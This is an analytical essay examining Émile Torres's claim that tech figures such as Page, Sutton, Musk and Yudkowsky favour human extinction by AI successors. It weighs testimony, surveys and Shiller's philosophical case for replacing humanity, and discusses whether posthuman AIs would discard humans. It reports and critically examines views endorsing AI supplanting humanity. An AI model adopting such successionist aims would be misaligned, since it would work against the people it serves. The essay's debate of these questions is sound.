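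At least one public remark by Page suggests that he did care whether humans survived. According to Fortune, he told Charlie Rose in 2014 that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which Page called a worthy goal. But he was praising a friend, and he may have used "humanity" in a broad sense that includes our digital descendants.

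Even if Musk's testimony is completely accurate, it does not make Page a pro-extinctionist in the strict sense. Saying that extinction would be fine so long as AI survives expresses what Torres calls extinction neutralism. None of the four accounts reports Page saying that the world would be better without us.

### How common is the view?

Torres claims that many others share Page and Sutton's view. In the April 2025 essay, Torres wrote that "many people in Silicon Valley" think we should try to create a world of digital beings to replace this one. Torres's strongest source is Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and Microsoft researcher who has long criticised the industry's culture.

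Lanier told an interviewer in 2025 that he hears the opinion "quite a lot". He described a recent lunch in Palo Alto at which some young AI scientists said they would never have a "bio baby". According to him, they thought having human babies is unethical because parents become committed to their child when they should be committed to the AI of the future. This goes well beyond anything Sutton or Verdon has said, since humanity would die out if everyone took the advice. But Lanier doesn't name the scientists, and we have only his paraphrase of a conversation over lunch, where people exaggerate and try out ideas they don't hold.

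Lanier said that "a lot of them" believe it would be good to wipe out people. The interviewer had asked him about people in AI who are anxious about human extinction, and "them" seems to refer to the believers in such scenarios whom he talks to, a much smaller group than everyone who works in AI. When Price interviewed him later that year for the Wall Street Journal, Lanier said that few people hold the belief, but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence". In his essay, as excerpted by Slashdot, Price likewise calls indifference to being pushed aside by AI "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers.

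The view has an organised following. Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI research firm and hosts a podcast, argues that the moral aim of artificial general intelligence should be to create a "worthy successor". By this he means a posthuman mind with such great abilities and moral worth that you would be happy to see it govern in humanity's place and decide how life develops from then on. Faggella is an AI successionist by this definition, because it concerns who should rule. But it leaves open whether any humans would live under the successor's government, so it doesn't settle whether he is a pro-extinctionist.

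In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea, which Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) described the following May. One speaker, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Carson plainly rejected the premise of the event, so we can't count everyone in the room as a supporter. Even if they had all agreed, we couldn't work out how common the view is, because an invitation to discuss worthy successors will mostly attract people who find the subject interesting. The symposium does show that the idea is respectable enough for people to discuss it in company under their own names.

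The journalist Jasmine Sun, who reports on AI subcultures in San Francisco, found a mixture of motives there. Qureshi's (2026) summary of a June 2026 podcast interview with her lists the wish to build a worthy successor, genuine optimism for humanity, the belief that technology can't be stopped, and the fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass". Sun's reporting supports Lanier's claim that such people exist, but the list doesn't show how common each motive is.

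A claim circulates online that 5 to 10 per cent of people in AI development would find it acceptable for AI to supplant us. The figure probably comes from the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, who informally tallied what AI professionals had told him in conversation. If so, the sample was whoever happened to discuss the subject with him. The tally could easily be too high, because a person who welcomes human extinction is more memorable than one who doesn't. It could also be too low if people who hold the view keep quiet about it around someone who works on preventing extinction.

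The large surveys of AI researchers don't measure how many would welcome human extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that its survey asked every respondent about the risk of extinction or a similar outcome in two different ways. The median answer in 2023 was a 5 per cent chance on most versions of the question and 10 per cent on one. One of the questions gives human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, but respondents were estimating only how likely such an outcome was, so a researcher who would welcome extinction could give the same 5 per cent answer as one who dreads it.

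Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. The other 97 per cent named a different greatest worry, but many of them may still mind the prospect of extinction and think it too unlikely or too distant to put first. Measuring support for the view would require asking researchers whether they would accept the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* if AI carried on, and separately whether they would prefer it.

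The answers to those two questions might be very different. Torres's April 2025 list of people who accept the normative claim includes both Faggella and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligent AI soon. Yudkowsky said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, but added that we don't face this choice. Far more people will accept such a trade in a thought experiment than want AI to replace us in the coming decades.

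Lanier's point about influence may matter more than any percentage, since a few people who run AI companies can do more to bring about a succession than thousands of researchers who approve of it. But the evidence is weakest about the views of the most influential people. Sutton has stated his view plainly but doesn't run a large AI company. Page was running Google when it bought DeepMind, and what we know of his view comes from a party guest's summary, two reconstructions by journalists and the testimony of a man who had fallen out with him.

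## Does accepting AI successors amount to favouring human extinction?

Sutton could accept human extinction, and so could Page if Musk's testimony is right, but there is no good evidence that either man would prefer it. To call them pro-extinctionists, Torres therefore needs an argument that leads from not minding human extinction to favouring it. It runs as follows:

1. Posthumans come to run the world.
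2. Humans are then useless to them but go on using resources.
3. So posthumans get rid of humans, or let them die out.
4. So anyone who wants posthumans in charge is promoting human extinction in practice, even if they are merely indifferent to it (extinction neutralism) or hope that humans will survive alongside posthumans (the coexistence view).

In the Truthdig essay on the Palm Springs bombing, Torres called neutralism "essentially indistinguishable from pro-extinctionism in practice". They took the point about resources from a philosopher who argues for replacing humanity.

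### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can create artificial beings who live much better lives than we do. He assumed that we will be able to build minds that match ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for love. He also assumed that we could leave out much of what makes human lives go badly, such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

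Shiller's moral premise starts from the widely accepted view that we should not benefit ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations. Climate change is the usual example, but our policies affect who is born. The people living in a hotter world would not have existed if we had acted differently, so they can't complain that we made them worse off. If we still acted wrongly, it must be because we chose a future with less well-being over one with more. Shiller argued that the same reasoning tells us to choose a future with much more well-being when we would lose comparatively little. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and artificial beings could get more well-being out of them than humans can, so he concluded that we should leave these resources to them.

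Shiller ruled out both suicide and forcing replacement on people who don't want it. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the last. He left open whether we have a duty to do any of this, and allowed that a right to reproductive freedom might entitle people to keep having human children.

Shiller is a pro-extinctionist on any of Torres's definitions, and he is not the only one. Eric Dietrich argued in *After The Humans Are Gone* that people and all other living things would benefit most if we built intelligent machines and then brought about our own extinction. An academic commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, credits earlier versions of the idea to Moravec in 1988 and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1994.

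But Shiller's argument doesn't support the conclusion Torres draws from it. Shiller was giving living humans a reason to have fewer human children. Torres cites him on resources and concludes that posthumans would have "good reason to euthanize us", but Shiller rejected that kind of force. The Truthdig essay quotes his call to "engineer our extinction" without mentioning any of the limits he put on it.

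### What Toby Ord does not say

Ord is a harder case for Torres than Shiller is, because Shiller argued for extinction himself. Ord writes only of "us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today" and never calls for the old species to die out. Torres argued that Ord nonetheless promotes a worldview under which it almost certainly would.

Ord's words are consistent with several futures. Everyone might choose to change, in which case *Homo sapiens* would disappear without anyone dying, or some people might change while others stayed as they are. Torres would call the first future terminal extinction, but it lacks most of what people dread about extinction.

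Even if Ord's premises did imply that the old species should disappear, we couldn't assume that he accepts this. Brennan says that effective altruists and longtermists talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they stop following an argument when its conclusions become too extreme. They often can't give a principled reason for stopping where they do. That may be a fault in their philosophy, but it is also a reason not to assume they hold every belief it seems to require.

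### Would posthumans keep humans around?

In the October 2026 post on successionism, Torres supports step 3 mainly by asking, rhetorically, why posthumans would keep us if we were useless and in the way. Torres refers readers to a longer manifesto for the details.

One answer is that people keep many things that are no use to them. Torres compares us to the white rhino, whose survival is irrelevant to our economic and political systems. Poachers reduced the northern white rhino to two females, which supports Torres's point, but the southern white rhino recovered from fewer than a hundred animals to well over ten thousand, partly because people wanted it to survive.

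Resources might not be a problem either. Torres says these movements want a future in which posthumans surround stars with solar collectors and spread across the universe. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation on that scale could leave the planet to us while giving up very little. Shiller's argument is much stronger on a crowded planet than in a nearly empty galaxy. But posthumans would have to care enough to make even that small sacrifice, and humans have let many species die out that they could have saved with little effort.

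Torres expects posthumans to care about efficiency because the AIs in question would share their builders' values, which Torres thinks amount to creating as much well-being as possible. An AI with that single goal might well decide that the matter in our bodies could be put to better use. But this reasoning applies best to strict utilitarians. It fits Sutton poorly, since he doubts there are universal values to give to AIs and does not want people to control them.

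In Sutton and Verdon's case, competition would be a better basis for step 3. Suppose most posthumans were fond of humans but a few groups spent nothing on them. Those groups might grow faster and eventually own everything, and humans could die out even though most posthumans didn't want that. The outcome would depend on whether posthumans could make and enforce laws to protect humans, as people do to protect nature reserves from developers. Competition therefore makes human extinction a serious risk of posthuman rule, but I see no basis here for the near-certainty that Torres's argument needs.

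### Foreseeing an outcome and favouring it

Even if Torres is right about posthumans, step 4 still depends on a link between accepting a result and favouring it, and people often accept results they don't favour. A government that builds a motorway knows that some drivers will die on it but doesn't want them to. Shiller himself allows that there may be a significant moral difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it.

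People who hold the coexistence view expect humans to survive, though Torres expects otherwise. If they are wrong, they may have been reckless, but that doesn't mean they favour extinction. Calling them pro-extinctionist "in practice" would mean applying the same label to a researcher who builds an AI to cure cancer and wrongly believes it is safe.

Torres's charge is stronger against neutralists. Someone who doesn't care whether *Homo sapiens* survives has no reason to give anything up for its sake. If protecting humans meant building AI more slowly, a neutralist and a pro-extinctionist might both refuse, while a sincere believer in coexistence would accept the delay. The neutralist and the pro-extinctionist would disagree only if posthumans were willing to share the world, because the pro-extinctionist would still want humans gone. So asking people what they would sacrifice to keep humans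 around would reveal more than asking whether they want us to die out.

### Becoming posthuman

Many of the people Torres accuses want to become posthuman themselves. Torres recognises that this differs from building separate AIs, which Torres compares to releasing an invasive species on an island. But in the 2025 essay on digital eugenics, Torres argued that people who upload their minds to computers would not survive, and quoted the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading a technologically sophisticated "form of suicide". Torres added that a computer could run two copies of the same uploaded mind. If both were you and one died, you would be alive and dead at once, which makes no sense.

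This argument shows that two copies can't both be you, but not that a single upload couldn't be. The philosopher Derek Parfit also argued that strict identity is not what matters in survival. Even if Pigliucci is right, people who upload themselves because they expect to live forever are making a terrible mistake, but they are not in favour of dying.

The argument also doesn't apply to people who want to keep their bodies. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes. He then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, though he would rather keep his body than become a computer program. Torres thinks Thiel wants a new species. Thiel may think of these changes as letting the same people live longer and better. Whether that counts as extinction depends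 on how much a human can change and still be human.

Even if transformation is voluntary, people who decline it would have to live in a world run by those who accepted. Torres's worry about useless humans would then apply to those who declined.

### Musk's bootloader

On 5 October 2026, Musk described the spread of superintelligence to the stars as "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and wrote that the world's richest man "is ready to replace humans with machines". Marcus was sharing a post by the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who wrote that Musk's "endgame is finally clear" and that Musk thinks humanity is "nothing more than" a bootloader.

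Torres writes that Dean Ball of OpenAI interpreted Musk in the same way, but Ball's reading was milder. Ball asked two other users, one of them Andreessen, whether they agreed with Musk that "we are building a successor species" for which humanity has been the bootloader. He did not say that Musk wanted humanity to go extinct, and a successor species might take over without wiping us out.

Musk makes a value judgement when he calls the spread of superintelligence a great success, but he doesn't say what should happen to humans. He calls it "a" success condition, so there could be others, and human survival might be one of them. His bootloader metaphor is also ambiguous. A bootloader hands control to the operating system and then has nothing left to do, which suggests that humans will lose power and purpose. But the computer keeps its bootloader and needs it again the next time it starts.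 Musk may not have chosen the image with much care, since he was writing a one-line reply to someone who had pointed out that he was already using the abbreviation "SI" in 2014.

The post is therefore good evidence that Musk would be proud of humanity for producing a superintelligence that spreads through space, but weak evidence that he wants humans replaced. In November, Torres cited Musk's "claims" that humanity is "nothing more than" a bootloader, but the phrase "nothing more than" is Miller's.

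### How wide is the label?

In the post on successionism, which appeared the day after Musk's, Torres gave examples of pro-extinctionists who are not successionists. They included Altman, who says that we must merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had written that "there is a chance" of radically modifying human biology, and that digital copies of human minds "might someday" help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres granted that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Torres's wording suggests that Amodei might think so in private, but nothing in the quotations indicates that he does. Torres's argument is again that humans would be useless to posthumans.

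Torres has more evidence in Yudkowsky's case. They report that his ideal future consists of digital beings living in vast computer simulations, and that he has likened continuing the biological species in a posthuman world to deliberately having a disabled child. If this is accurate, Yudkowsky holds something close to the replacement view. Torres also quotes him asking whether we are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around, but this was a question, not a claim, and the words "to keep around" are Torres's.

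Yudkowsky thinks that nobody currently knows how to build a superintelligence that wouldn't kill everyone, and wants to halt the research until somebody does. Sutton opposes central control of AI and tells people to embrace succession. The two men may have similar hopes for the distant future, but anyone who wants *Homo sapiens* to survive the next few decades has good reason to support Yudkowsky against Sutton. Calling both men "pro-extinctionist" obscures this difference. Torres can fairly reply that people who join a campaign to save humanity deserve to know what its leaders hope will happen to humanity afterwards.

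The label also covers people who expect humans to lose power but survive. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Some readers took him to be endorsing a utopia in which AIs look after people and make the decisions. Torres classes him as a pro-extinctionist of Yudkowsky's kind. But if those readers are right, he is defending a version of the coexistence view, because humans would still exist in that utopia.

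Brennan had already made a similar objection to the TESCREAL label. Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders find strange, such as that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But Brennan argues that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without wanting anyone to become posthuman.

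Torres has denied claiming that everyone who identifies with one of the seven movements is a TESCREAList, and excludes effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare. In October 2026 Torres defined a TESCREAList as someone who accepts the dominant Silicon Valley worldview, which they say centres on a posthuman future in space. This answers Brennan's objection, but if people count as TESCREALists only when they accept a posthuman future, the claim that nearly all TESCREALists accept one is true by definition.

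James Hughes, who directs a technology think tank, and the researcher Eli Sennesh objected on political grounds in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They argued that critics had lumped different philosophies together as a conspiracy of Silicon Valley elites and ignored the progressive wing of each. They were still criticising the acronym two years later, in the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). "Conspiracy" is too strong a word for Torres and Gebru's argument, because they point to real overlaps in people and ideas. The existence of left-wing transhumanists also does not show whether *Homo sapiens* would survive under posthuman rule. Verdon, Sutton and Page do not seem to have answered Torres's inference. Other accelerationists have denied wanting to get rid of people, which is a cruder accusation than Torres's.

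Some opponents of successionism don't accept Torres's wider category. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit called successionist ideologies "both false and dangerous". He argued that they appeal to AI developers who are uncomfortable knowing their work is dangerous, because they let those developers see themselves as heroes. He also accused successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then acting as if they had shown that the succession we are likely to get would be good.

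Kulveit does not reject the modest claim. He allows that a much wiser humanity might decide, after reflection, to hand over to something else. He objects to a handover now, which most people don't want and which could happen only through "force or trickery". Torres's argument from uselessness would apply to Kulveit's distant handover just as it does to Ord's transformation, so the label "pro-extinctionist" could apply to Kulveit, a fierce critic of successionism, as well as to its supporters.

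### Torres on voluntary extinction

Torres has been accused of inconsistency because they do not oppose every kind of human extinction. In 2023 they told the Guardian that they saw nothing wrong with everyone choosing not to have children, which would lead to final extinction.

The difference is consent. If everyone freely decided not to have children, extinction would not be imposed on anyone, whereas AI developers are deciding for billions of people who have not agreed. This fits Torres's equivalence view, on which the only bad thing about extinction is the dying. Torres can also consistently hope that humanity survives, as they say they do, because one can value something without thinking that people are obliged to continue it.

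But consent is a condition on how the species may acceptably end, and a pro-extinctionist can accept that condition. Shiller, the clearest pro-extinctionist, does. Unlike Torres, he thinks the world would be better if we were replaced. Torres thinks only that a voluntary end would not be wrong.

Torres's position is close to the neutralist's. Torres does not regard the absence of *Homo sapiens* as bad in itself, and neither does a neutralist once posthumans exist. If that were enough to make someone a pro-extinctionist, Torres would be one. Torres must instead be objecting that neutralists support building something that could end the species without its agreement. This objection is serious, but it depends on what posthumans would do and on whether people get a say.
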